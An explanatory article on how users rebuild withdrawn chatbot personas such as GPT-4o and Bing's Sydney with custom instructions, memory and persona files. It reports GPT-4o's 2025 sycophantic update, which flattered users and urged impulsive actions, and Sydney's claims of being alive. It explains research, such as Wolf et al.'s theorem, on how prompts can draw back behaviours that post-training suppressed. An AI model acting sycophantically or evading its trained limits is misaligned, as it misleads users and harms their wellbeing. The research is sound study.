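# How user communities recreate withdrawn chatbot behaviour with shared prompts and instructions

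## How a chatbot's behaviour is set, and how GPT-4o was withdrawn

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue any text it receives. Companies retrain or replace these models every few months, and each change can alter a chatbot's abilities and its manner, including how warm it sounds, how readily it agrees and how much it jokes. Some users who dislike the new manner try to get the old one back by describing it in the newer model's settings, and they use forums to share the wordings that seem to work.

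The best-known case concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and retired from ChatGPT in February 2026. Users have also become attached to other companies' models. In August 2025, about 200 people in San Francisco held a funeral for Claude 3, a family of models from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Both are cases of withdrawn behaviour, meaning behaviour that users can no longer get by default because the developer has changed or retired the model.

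When a developer removes a behaviour that users can restore with written instructions, the removal at least changes the default for everyone who leaves the settings alone. Whether it makes a difference for the people who most wanted the old behaviour is harder to say, and depends on which part of the system produced the behaviour and exactly what the company took away.

### The layers that produce a reply

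ChatGPT's reply to a message depends partly on how the model was trained, months earlier, and partly on the text the service gives the model. That text combines standing instructions, notes about the user, passages from files and the conversation so far.

| Layer | What it contributes | Who controls it | What a ChatGPT user can edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers that fix how the model responds to any given text | OpenAI | Nothing |
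| Post-training | Manners, limits and default personality | OpenAI | Nothing directly, though user ratings can feed into later training |
| System prompt | The developer's standing instructions | OpenAI | Nothing |
| Custom instructions | The user's standing instructions | The user | All of it, up to a length limit |
| Saved memory | Notes about the user | The user, with ChatGPT | The user can add notes, delete them or switch the feature off |
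| Files | Documents for the model to consult | The user | All of it |
| Conversation | The messages so far | The user and the model in turn | The user's own messages |

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Post-training, the later stage that shapes how the model responds, changes these weights. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure. Trainers start with a base model and teach it to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and the trainers update the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The signals include correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The relative importance given to each signal shapes the model's final behaviour.

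The system prompt is much quicker to change, since it is only text placed before the conversation. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the company used it on 22 January 2026 to make the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Users do not normally see this text and may not know it exists.

Users write their own custom instructions, which sit below the system prompt and apply at once to every chat, including chats already under way. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* gives a limit of 1,500 characters on the Free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan, and 5,000 on the others. These limits allow roughly 250 and 800 words of English, which is enough to describe a voice but hardly enough to hold a long shared history.

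Memory holds more of that history. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* distinguishes saved memories, which are details the user has explicitly asked ChatGPT to keep, from a second setting that lets it draw on past chats. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT does not remember every detail from past chats. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, the company extended memory from saved notes to all of a user's past conversations on 10 April 2025. Users can switch off either source. OpenAI advises users who want to clear a fact completely to look for it in the memory summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, stored files and connected apps.

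Files can be far longer than custom instructions. When a file is too long to include whole, the service can use retrieval, which looks up the passages that seem relevant and adds only those. A passage that the search misses has no effect on the reply. Parts of a long conversation can also be left out. A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a ChatGPT conversation exceeds this limit, the service shortens it, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts were removed.

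People can control one more layer of instructions if they use OpenAI's models through its paid programming interface, or API, instead of the ChatGPT app. There, the customer writes the standing instructions that an application sends with each request, though OpenAI can still add its own system messages.

These texts can contradict one another, so OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how it wants its models to behave, ranks them by authority. "Root" rules rank highest. They come only from the document itself, and no message can override them. Below them are system rules from OpenAI, then instructions from developers, then instructions from users, and finally guidelines, which context alone can override. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. Quoted text and the contents of files have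 no authority unless an instruction grants it. A document that describes an old persona (the stable character, voice and attitude that a chatbot presents) is therefore only information until the user tells the model to adopt that persona.

A behaviour's place in this order determines how freely a user may change it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists tone and style as guidelines. Truthfulness and objectivity are firmer defaults, which only an explicit instruction can override. Avoiding sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests) is also a default that users can override. Users cannot override the root-level section OpenAI added in October 2025, which discourages language likely to isolate them or make them rely emotionally on the assistant, even if they regard it as a companion.

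So what one person remembers as an old model's warmth may combine a tone that users are free to request, a degree of agreement that they can probably request, and encouragement of dependence that no instruction is supposed to allow. These rules describe how OpenAI intends its models to behave, and the company says its production models do not yet fully match the document.

### Three things that users call removal

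A user who complains that OpenAI "took 4o away" may mean any of several events, and which one they mean affects how to judge an attempt to undo it.

Developers sometimes reduce a behaviour on purpose, and sycophancy is a clear example. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports that the company collected examples that would normally lead a model to over-agree, and trained GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o, not to do so. On prompts written to provoke sycophancy, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6%. The first figure is presumably for the GPT-4o then in ChatGPT, since the surrounding comparisons are with that model. Neither figure measures everyday conversation, where such provocation is rarer. OpenAI also acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can make users less satisfied, so some of the people who miss the old behaviour miss what the company meant to reduce.

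A change of style can also accompany a change that the developer wanted for other reasons. OpenAI described GPT-5 as less effusively agreeable than GPT-4o, with fewer unnecessary emojis and subtler follow-ups. The company intended some of this, but it does not seem to have intended the loss of warmth that users reported, since it spent the following months restoring it. It credited users' preference for GPT-4o's style with shaping GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and added settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Still, warmth is hard to separate clearly from sycophancy. Making a model less effusively agreeable is both a change of tone and a safety measure, and a training method that penalises empty praise may well penalise some sincere encouragement too.

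Finally, a company can end access to an entire model. Users then lose all of its behaviours, including habits that nobody decided to remove or thought to write down. Prompts cannot restore the model's weights, but at best they can lead another model to produce similar replies.

Most attempts at recreation mix all three. A user might ask a new model to be playful and affectionate, to take the user's side without lecturing, and to carry on as the companion of the past year. Playfulness is a matter of style, and OpenAI offers settings for it. Asking the model to take the user's side may restore sycophancy, depending on how far the model carries it. The last request is for a particular model that has been withdrawn. The user may call the attempt a success even if it restores only the style, which is one reason to be careful with reports that a shared text "works".

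### GPT-4o and the April 2025 update

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. *Hello GPT‑4o* (OpenAI, 2024) described a model that could work across audio, images and text in real time (the "o" stands for "omni") and answer speech in about a third of a second on average. The company said much less about the model's personality, which later became the main reason people gave for wanting it back.

The name GPT-4o covered a series of models. By May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to the version in ChatGPT, each with new post-training, and its release notes record changes in the model's style. OpenAI said that users tended to prefer the August 2024 update, but that it did not yet know how to describe in detail what had changed. In November 2024 the model's writing became more natural. On 29 January 2025 it became more enthusiastic with emojis, and on 27 March OpenAI reported that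 it was more concise and used fewer of them. Users who want "the real 4o" may therefore remember different models.

The update that followed introduced the clearest example of a behaviour that a developer later removed on purpose. OpenAI released it over 24 and 25 April 2025. In the release notes, OpenAI promised a model that was more proactive and better at guiding conversations towards productive outcomes, but the updated model's responses were aimed at pleasing users. OpenAI later wrote that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company connected this behaviour with risks to mental health and with emotional over-reliance.

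By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had thus used written instructions as an emergency remedy for a fault in post-training, though they did not work well enough for it to leave the faulty model in place. Users who write instructions to bring sycophancy back are using the same method for the opposite purpose, but their instructions have less authority than OpenAI's.

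OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and that the resulting responses were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The second, published on 2 May, described the training. The update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

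An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and training compares two replies. The candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on the thumbs signal, while the flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the trainers add the thumbs signal with weight *w*, the totals become 0.8 + 0.4*w* and 0.6 + 0.9*w*, so the flattering reply has the higher total once *w* passes 0.4. Nobody has chosen to reward flattery, and the candid reply still scores higher on the main signal. OpenAI did not give its real weights, and its signals are certainly more complicated, but it described an effect in the same direction when it said that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers.

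Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen cases in which a user's memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. It had extended memory to all past conversations only two weeks before the update. This is a problem for people who later rebuilt GPT-4o's persona from saved notes, because the notes that preserve their shared history can also make the chatbot more sycophantic.

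OpenAI's review before release had missed the model's sycophancy. The automated tests gave good results, and the small number of users in a trial liked the new model. Some of the experienced staff who talk to each model before launch felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were not checking for sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI released the model on the strength of the positive results despite the testers' concerns, and afterwards called this the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests, to let personality problems block a launch, and to announce even subtle changes.

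A trial that measures whether people like a model cannot easily detect a fault when that fault is the model's likeability. Anyone who judges a recreated persona by how good it feels to talk to has the same problem, and forum users seldom have another way to judge.

In its first explanation, OpenAI also argued that no single default could suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week, and that users should have more control over the chatbot's behaviour where this was safe and feasible. It pointed them to custom instructions. Users would later use the same tool to try to restore parts of the behaviour that OpenAI was removing from the default.

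### Replacement, return and retirement

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and made it the default in ChatGPT, replacing GPT-4o and four other models, which users could no longer choose. GPT-5 was less sycophantic by default. OpenAI said it was also significantly better at following instructions, including custom instructions, which made it more responsive to users who asked for a different personality.

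Complaints filled ChatGPT's main forum on Reddit almost at once. Some came from people whose working routines had broken. In a post that drew 10,000 upvotes, one user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. Platformer observed that the lack of warning made the reaction worse. On the Sunday after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4o would return and admitted that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on had been "a mistake". The model came back only for paying users, and Altman said the company would watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it.

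The restored GPT-4o service differed slightly from the original. From September 2025, OpenAI could send sensitive or emotional messages to a different model from the one the user had picked, a practice known as routing. A subscriber who chose GPT-4o for companionship might therefore get another model's reply to the messages that mattered most to them.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave fifteen days' notice of GPT-4o's final retirement. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming, and because they preferred its conversational style and warmth. The company argued that newer models now had better personalities and more controls, and that nearly all use had moved to GPT-5.2. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI said that retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models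 most people used.

OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o because few people used it and it had an adequate replacement. The company did not cite safety, although it had treated sycophancy as a safety matter in 2025. The retirement may still have removed a dangerous behaviour.

The 0.1% figure is also ambiguous, because OpenAI did not say whether it was a share of all users or only of those who could still select GPT-4o. If it was a share of all users, it included many people on free accounts who could not choose the model, and it would understate GPT-4o's popularity among subscribers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put the figure at about 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users. A larger estimate of daily users would raise that number in proportion. Either way, the group was a very small share of ChatGPT's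 users but large enough to keep several forums active.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, counts 641 days from release to retirement, 451 of them as the default, the longest run of any model except ChatGPT's first. Until 3 April, business and education customers could still use it in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that a customer sets up with its own instructions and files.

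| Date | Event in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o |
| 24–25 April 2025 | The sycophantic update reaches users |
| 27–29 April 2025 | OpenAI changes the system prompt, then restores the earlier version |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o |
| 10 August 2025 | Altman announces the return of GPT-4o |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI gives notice of retirement |
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT |
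| 3 April 2026 | Access ends for custom GPTs of business and education customers |

After OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, developers could still use some snapshots (fixed, dated versions) through the API. But the version that tracked ChatGPT's GPT-4o was removed from the API on 17 February 2026, and Wu notes that OpenAI never released a dated snapshot of the later model. The most recent snapshot dates from November 2024, before the changes of 2025. OpenAI will shut down the remaining snapshots on 14 January 2027.

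Some users were still petitioning for GPT-4o eight months after its retirement, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. In November 2026, Blake's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) reported similar complaints about the end of a later model, GPT-5.6, whose admirers considered its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior.

According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, existing conversations and projects passed to newer models, and custom GPTs moved automatically to the closest equivalent. Custom instructions apply to every chat, whichever model answers. The layers that users can edit therefore stayed in place while OpenAI replaced the layers beneath them. Anyone who reopened an old conversation after 13 February could compare the old and new models directly, because the instructions and history were the same but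 different weights produced the next reply.

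## Why instructions can bring back a behaviour that training reduced

Post-training usually makes a behaviour less likely by default but does not remove the model's ability to produce it. A prompt can then make the behaviour likely again without changing the weights.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, published on Anthropic's research blog, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain the return of such behaviour in terms of characters. During pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict text by and about many people, real and fictional, which it can do well only by learning how each kind of person talks. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the helpful Assistant, but the model can still produce the others. Marks and his co-authors present this as a useful way of thinking that others had proposed before them, and they are unsure how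 much of a chatbot's behaviour it explains.

### The Sydney case

An early example is the chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. It kept calling itself Sydney, an internal codename that the underlying model had learned during training, according to the encyclopedia article *Sydney (Microsoft)*. Gizmodo's *Sydney, We Barely Knew You* recounts that users posted conversations in which it said it was alive and hinted at plans for world domination. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, reports that it had already unsettled people who used it months before the public launch.

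Microsoft curbed Bing's Sydney persona within days. Document Journal (2023) reported limits on the length and content of chats, and Bing began to end conversations when users asked about its feelings. When a Bloomberg reporter asked to call it Sydney, the chatbot replied it had nothing to tell her about Sydney, according to Gizmodo Australia. Some users campaigned for the persona's return under the slogan #FreeSydney and compared the change to a lobotomy, PiunikaWeb (2023) reported. Microsoft soon began to relax the limits, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said Bing might one day let users talk to Sydney again, Business Insider reported.

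Someone outside Microsoft later got the chatbot to speak as Sydney again without access to its weights. The February measures may have left the persona in the model, since limiting chats does not require changing the weights. But the revived Sydney may also have been an imitation. By then users had posted many of the original's conversations, and a capable model can play a character it knows only from descriptions. The same uncertainty applies when people recreate GPT-4o on a newer model.

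### The mixture model

Some simple arithmetic shows how a few sentences can undo a large reduction. Suppose that a model's text is a mixture of two characters, the default Assistant and an old persona. Before the model receives any instructions, the old persona has a share *a* of the mixture and the Assistant has the rest. (Statisticians call *a* a weight, but it has nothing to do with model weights.)

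Now suppose that a user describes the old persona, and that each sentence of the description is *k* times likelier to occur in text that involves the old persona than in text that involves the Assistant. A sentence about affectionate teasing might have this property. Each sentence is then evidence about which character comes next, and by Bayes' theorem it multiplies the odds of the old persona by *k*. After *n* sentences the odds are

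*a* / (1 − *a*) × *k*ⁿ

To turn odds into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves. The table uses *k* = 3.

| Persona sentences | Probability of the old persona if *a* = 0.001 | Probability if *a* = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 5 | about 20% | about 0.02% |
| 10 | about 98% | about 6% |
| 15 | over 99.9% | about 93% |

Suppose a developer cuts the persona's share from one in a thousand to one in a million. If each sentence of instructions triples the persona's odds, the user can make up for this thousandfold cut with only six or seven more sentences, because 3⁶ is 729 and 3⁷ is 2,187. The custom instructions on ChatGPT's Free plan have just enough room for fifteen sentences of 100 characters each.

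The reduction still matters a lot for everyone else. If 500 million people each received one reply under the default settings, about 500,000 of those replies would be in the old persona at the higher share, and 500 at the lower. The same training can therefore protect nearly all users while barely slowing down someone determined to bring the persona back.

These values of *a* and *k* are invented, and OpenAI has published neither value for GPT-4o's manner in its later models. The formula is also hard to apply to a replacement model, because GPT-5.2 does not contain GPT-4o as one of its characters. At best, it has learned a similar character from other text and perhaps from conversations with GPT-4o that people posted online.

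### The theorem behind it

The arithmetic simplifies a theorem from *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, by Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023). They study harmful behaviour, so they divide a model's text into an ill-behaved component, with share *a*, and a well-behaved one. They score each sentence from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good. β measures how sharply the two components differ. It is a lower limit on the average logarithm of the ratio *k* above, so *k* corresponds to e^β.

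Let γ be a negative number that the ill-behaved component's average score never exceeds, and let ε be any small margin. The theorem guarantees that some prompt with a length of

(1/β) × (ln 1/*a* + ln 1/ε + ln 4)

sentences will bring the average score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε. With *k* = 3 and ε = 0.1, this works out at ten sentences when *a* is one in a thousand and sixteen when it is one in a million. However small *a* is, a long enough prompt exists, as long as *a* is not zero.

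The mixture itself assumes little, because any probability distribution can be written as a mixture of two others. The stronger assumptions are that the ill-behaved component stays ill-behaved whatever the prompt contains, and that each new sentence keeps separating the two components by at least β on average, however much text has come before. If the difference between them fades as the text grows, the user may need more sentences than the formula gives. The proof also draws its prompts from the ill-behaved component, which nobody can isolate in a real model. It shows that a suitable prompt exists, but not that a forum user would write it. And it covers only the next sentence, whereas someone who wants a companion back wants the character to last for months.

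Wolf and colleagues extended the theorem to conditions closer to those in ChatGPT. If there is a protective system prompt, the user has to write more, roughly in proportion to the system prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's early replies mostly come from the well-behaved component and count as evidence for it, so the user has to outweigh them too. If the developer generates several replies and sends only the best, the user's prompt needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of replies.

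To test the theory, the researchers used Llama 2 13B chat, an open model from Meta, and trained a copy of it to behave disagreeably as a stand-in for the hidden component. About three sentences typical of the copy were enough to make the original behave similarly, and Llama's default system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. For the behaviours they examined, they estimated starting shares between about one in 66 million and one in ten trillion, and values of β between 5 and 20. When β is 5, each sentence multiplies the odds by about 150. Both the default behaviour and the effect of each sentence may therefore be far stronger in a real model than in the table, though these estimates rest on the stand-in.

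Wolf and colleagues found that β was about five times as large in the post-trained model as in the same model before post-training. They conjecture that training made the unwanted behaviour rarer but easier to pick out with a prompt. Suppose training cuts *a* from one in a thousand to one in a million, but also raises *k* from 3 to 243, a fivefold increase in its logarithm. The user then needs three sentences instead of seven to make the old persona the more likely character. The conjecture would fit OpenAI's report that GPT-5 was both less sycophantic by default and better at following custom instructions.

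### What later experiments found

Later experiments broadly support the idea that post-training lowers the initial probability of a behaviour, though the arithmetic needed correction. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after it was trained to follow instructions. They gave both versions long series of examples of unwanted behaviour and measured how likely each was to continue in the same way. The trained version started lower, but with enough examples both reached a high level. Training had made the behaviour less likely at the start but had not removed the model's ability to pick it up from examples.

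The training method also matters. In small models Arora and colleagues built from scratch, a modest amount of training on good examples mainly changed the starting shares. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers changed more of what the models had learned about each task, including the task the researchers wanted to keep. Larger models needed more training before the unwanted tasks stopped returning. The researchers also found that curves with no basis in Bayes' theorem fitted their results about as well as curves based on it, so they do not claim to have proved that language models reason in a Bayesian way.

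Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested personas directly in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They showed Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 answers in the manner of, for example, a narcissist or a moral nihilist, then asked whether it would say various statements. As the examples increased, the probability of an answer in character followed an S-curve, hardly changing at first, then rising steeply and levelling off. The formula above gives the same shape, and predictions from the team's version of it had a correlation of 0.98 with held-out results.

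A steep rise like this could easily mislead a user building a persona description line by line. Several lines seem to have no effect, and then one appears to bring the old character back. The user may credit that line and share it, although the result depended mostly on the earlier lines.

Bigelow and colleagues also found that each further example adds less evidence than the one before, so evidence accumulates more slowly than the simple formula implies. If total evidence grew with the number of sentences to the power 0.7, an exponent invented for illustration, and the first sentence still tripled the odds, the old persona would become the likelier character after about 14 sentences at a share of one in a thousand, and after about 38 at one in a million. After the thousandfold reduction, the user would therefore need 24 extra sentences. That is too many for the Free plan's custom instructions,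 but still possible on a paid plan. The experiment used examples and small models, so the right figure for a description in ChatGPT could be quite different.

### Personas inside the model

Researchers have also looked for personas inside the model. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, from which it calculates the next word. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that some directions in these numbers correspond to character traits. They prompted a model to show a trait, then to suppress it, and called the difference between the average activations a persona vector. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), they found vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and researchers could strengthen a trait by adding its vector to the activations or weaken it by subtracting the vector.

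Bigelow and colleagues found that adding a persona's vector had the same effect as raising the persona's starting share in the mixture model, and that fewer examples were then needed to bring the persona out.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published versions from many points in its training. They found usable persona vectors after only 0.22% of pre-training. Traits varied, however, and humour had barely emerged by the end of pre-training. The early vectors kept changing, but the researchers could still use them to steer the finished chat model. Sycophancy declined only when the developers trained the model on preferred and rejected answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training "only tunes its volume". *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports a similar result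 for emotion, which researchers could detect as accurately inside models with only pre-training as inside the tuned versions.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) compared the activations of three open models playing 275 roles with those of the Assistant, each model's default character. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the Assistant, which lay at one extreme. Consultants and reviewers were near it, while bards and ghosts were far away. When the researchers pushed the activations slightly away from the Assistant, the models took on other roles more completely, and a stronger push often produced a mystical, theatrical style.

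Ordinary conversation could also move a model along this axis. Coding and practical questions kept it near the Assistant, but it drifted when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed it to reflect on its own nature. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to their default character. The conversations that caused drift are common among people who treat a chatbot as a companion, so some of them may be moving a new model away from its default before they write any instructions.

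These studies explain the return of general traits better than the return of a particular character. Chen's method finds a direction for sycophancy, but none of these studies found one for GPT-4o's character. The experiments used open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so they are indirect evidence about the much larger systems behind ChatGPT.

### Where the mixture model fails

If a persona's share is exactly zero, the formula gives zero no matter how many sentences the user adds. Ordinary post-training does not seem to reduce the share to zero, but Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, came close by editing the weights for that purpose. Their reasons included Sydney and the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Their method finds a direction for the unwanted persona, then trains the model so that a request for that persona leaves it in nearly the same internal state as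 a request for a better-behaved counterpart.

Forgetting was scored from 0, when the persona dominated the replies, to 100, when a judge found no trace of it. For sycophancy on request, Llama 3.1 8B scored 3.6 before the edit and 100 after it, while its average on general ability tests fell from 68.7 to 65.8. The same edit brought Gemma 4 12B to 77.9, while six existing methods all scored below 1 on that model. Some existing methods scored well in other tests only because they had damaged the model so badly that it produced almost no readable answers.

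Even the successful edit did not fully remove sycophancy. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite each request for sycophancy up to five times, Llama's score dropped from 99.5 to 75.5, while its score for impoliteness stayed at 100. So a developer can make some personas very hard to reach, with moderate drawbacks, but sycophancy seems to be among the harder ones to suppress. OpenAI's account of GPT-5 describes training the model not to over-agree, which is closer to making over-agreement less frequent than to eliminating it.

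The formula also uses the same *k* for every sentence, whoever wrote it. Developers train their models to rank instructions by source, so a sentence that conflicts with a higher-ranked rule should have a *k* close to 1. At *k* = 1.1, a user would need 73 sentences to make a persona with a starting probability of one in a thousand the more likely character, and at *k* = 1 no number would be enough. OpenAI's rules are much firmer on emotional dependence than on tone, so one persona description might quickly restore the jokes and pet names but have much less effect on the model's willingness to encourage dependence.

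The size of the context window can also limit how long a persona lasts. If the user typed the description into the chat rather than into custom instructions, it can drop out once the conversation outgrows the window. Each reply in the default manner also adds evidence for the Assistant persona, so the user's persona may fade during a long conversation even though the user has changed nothing. Some users keep the description in a persona file, a document that a model can consult in later chats, but they still depend on the service to supply the right part of it.

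Finally, the formula describes only what one model would write next, and a service can intervene before or after that point. Microsoft limited the length of Bing chats, which restricted how much evidence a user could build up, and its rule about feelings ended a conversation whatever the model was about to write. Similarly, a user can make the old persona almost certain in the chosen model, but OpenAI's routing can still send the message to a different one.

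## How users write a persona and its history into files

When a model is withdrawn, many users treat the instructions and conversations they still have as the persona itself. According to *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026), users preserve a companion as a summarised character description, an exported chat log, a personality prompt or a snapshot of its memory, and some talk about it as if it could run on one service after another. Copying a persona's files to another model or service is known as porting. The resulting persona depends on the new model and on what the user puts in the files.

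### From old chats to a new service

*Rob and Lani's Companion / ChatGPT Migration Guide* (2026) gives one of the fuller sets of directions. Rob moved a companion named Lani from ChatGPT to Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, after GPT-5 replaced the older models. The guide starts with the notes that ChatGPT has saved about the user. The user copies them from the settings page, or asks ChatGPT to list them word for word, and then sorts them.

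Directions for the new model go into persona.txt, facts go into misc.txt, and summaries of past conversations go into separate history files. For example, one of Rob's notes recorded that Rob preferred full, flowing sentences to short fragments. Rob rewrote it as a command and put it in persona.txt. Another note recorded an argument about a poem in which the chatbot had been right and Rob wrong, and Rob put it in misc.txt.

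Users can quickly load the files into a project, a folder with its own instructions and files. Claude, ChatGPT and xAI's chatbot Grok all offer projects, and Google's Gemini has an equivalent called Gems. The user pastes the persona's instructions into one box and uploads everything else. Services combine instructions differently. In ChatGPT, a project's instructions override the user's general custom instructions, according to OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT*, so a persona kept in the general settings can stop working inside a project with its own instructions. Claude merges the two sets, and Rob warns against leaving anything in the general settings that contradicts the persona.

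The user then talks to the new version, compares it with the old one, changes a line and tries again. Rob starts a new conversation after each change, which keeps earlier replies from influencing the next test.

A Taiwanese blogger describes a slower process in *Chatgpt to Gemini* (Yi-Jia x Cheng-Yun's Love Daily), posted on 30 January 2026, the day after OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement. The user gathers personality settings and core memories into one Word document of "personality anchors", exports the whole chat history and gives both to Gemini. Whenever a reply sounds wrong, the user describes the problem, restates the setting Gemini should have followed and says how to correct it. The blogger advises getting one conversation right before opening others, and says the persona took about two months to settle.

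Those corrections gave Gemini more text to work from without retraining it, and each reply in the right voice became another example for it to continue from. Over two months, the blogger may also have got used to the new voice, and had no way to separate the two effects.

### Two guides compared

The shortest popular method is an interview with the chatbot, which takes about ten minutes. *AI companion porting*, an undated guide by Weathergirl, who reports working on language models since 2023, tells the user to ask the chatbot to pretend to be a character and fill in a form. The form begins with five to seven archetypes, such as Trickster or Lost Boy, then asks about personality, fears, goals, appearance, childhood, job, favourite films, car and pets, and how the character and the user see each other.

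The user then cuts the answers to under 400 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), or roughly 2,000 characters. Weathergirl chose this size for character-chat sites whose models take in about 4,000 tokens at once. A 400-token description leaves about 3,600 for everything else, including the conversation. Services with more room can take a longer version, with an optional "Memories" line that lists as many shared events as will fit.

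According to Weathergirl, a chatbot's personality forms around archetypes, which in turn suggest a likely biography. The guide offers trial and error as evidence, and its author admits to not knowing why archetypes work better than other labels. The idea is at least compatible with the view that models learn many characters during training. A single word such as "Trickster" may evoke a whole family of characters, which is useful when space is short, but the user wants one specific character.

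Rob's method takes much more work and produces a larger set of files, with separate places for persona instructions, miscellaneous facts and history. If the voice is still wrong, Rob suggests collecting five to ten of the old chatbot's replies, each 200 to 400 words long. Rob prefers showing these to the new chatbot and asking what instructions would bring it closer to the old voice, but the user can also keep them in the project as a permanent file, with a line telling the model to imitate them.

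| | Weathergirl | Rob |
|---|---|---|
| Traits | Archetypes and a biography | Commands in a persona file |
| Voice | Left to follow from the archetypes | Commands, plus 1,000 to 4,000 words of old replies if needed |
| Shared facts | An optional line of memories | Separate files, updated daily |
| Main cost | Little detail about how the character writes | Upkeep, and more text than some services can load at once |

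Weathergirl promises that the short description will preserve the character's writing style, but the form has no question about how the character writes. A model can get the character's fears and car right and still write in its own usual rhythm. Weathergirl also says it matters little if the old model is gone, because a newer one with access to the same memories will produce much the same biography. The biography may be similar, but the newer model will describe the character in its own words.

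A third template, from flamekeptfox's *When Platforms Shift or Access Gets Lost*, is meant to record the voice directly. In it, flamekeptfox asks the chatbot to describe its sentence length, swearing and habits when happy or intense, then to name its moods and say when each appears. The template, last revised in March 2026, also has sections for pet names, shared rituals, defining moments, ways the persona should never sound, and a log of changes. The user then shortens the document into a "Continuity Key" for services with little space.

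In both Weathergirl's guide and flamekeptfox's, the chatbot writes the first draft of its own description. Some users give the chatbot more control over its instructions. *Large Language Lovers* (2026), an interview and survey study of people with AI partners, reports that one participant's companion had written all its own instructions. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) reports that another user deleted much of her system prompt after her chatbot complained that the prompt was too controlling. A chatbot's draft is easy to get, but a model may describe its own writing inaccurately, so the user still needs to check the draft against real replies.

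### Why samples carry style that adjectives miss

A description such as "warm and witty" fits many voices, so a new model may follow it perfectly and still sound nothing like the old one. A sample reply shows details that the user may never have noticed, such as where the joke comes, how long the sentences are and what is left out.

In *Test-Time-Matching*, Zhan, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a system to play characters from novels. When they asked language models to summarise a character's personality, the summaries tended to be generic and cautious, and they had to write more detailed requests to get anything specific. Persona files written by chatbots probably tend to be generic and cautious too.

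They solved this by separating personality, memory and style. The system first writes a plain reply based on the character's personality and background. It then looks up relevant facts and corrects the reply. Finally, it rewrites the reply in the character's voice, using a list of habits and common words, along with similar lines the character has spoken. Rob's files divide the material in much the same way, but a chatbot receives them together and has to get the content, facts and voice right in a single reply.

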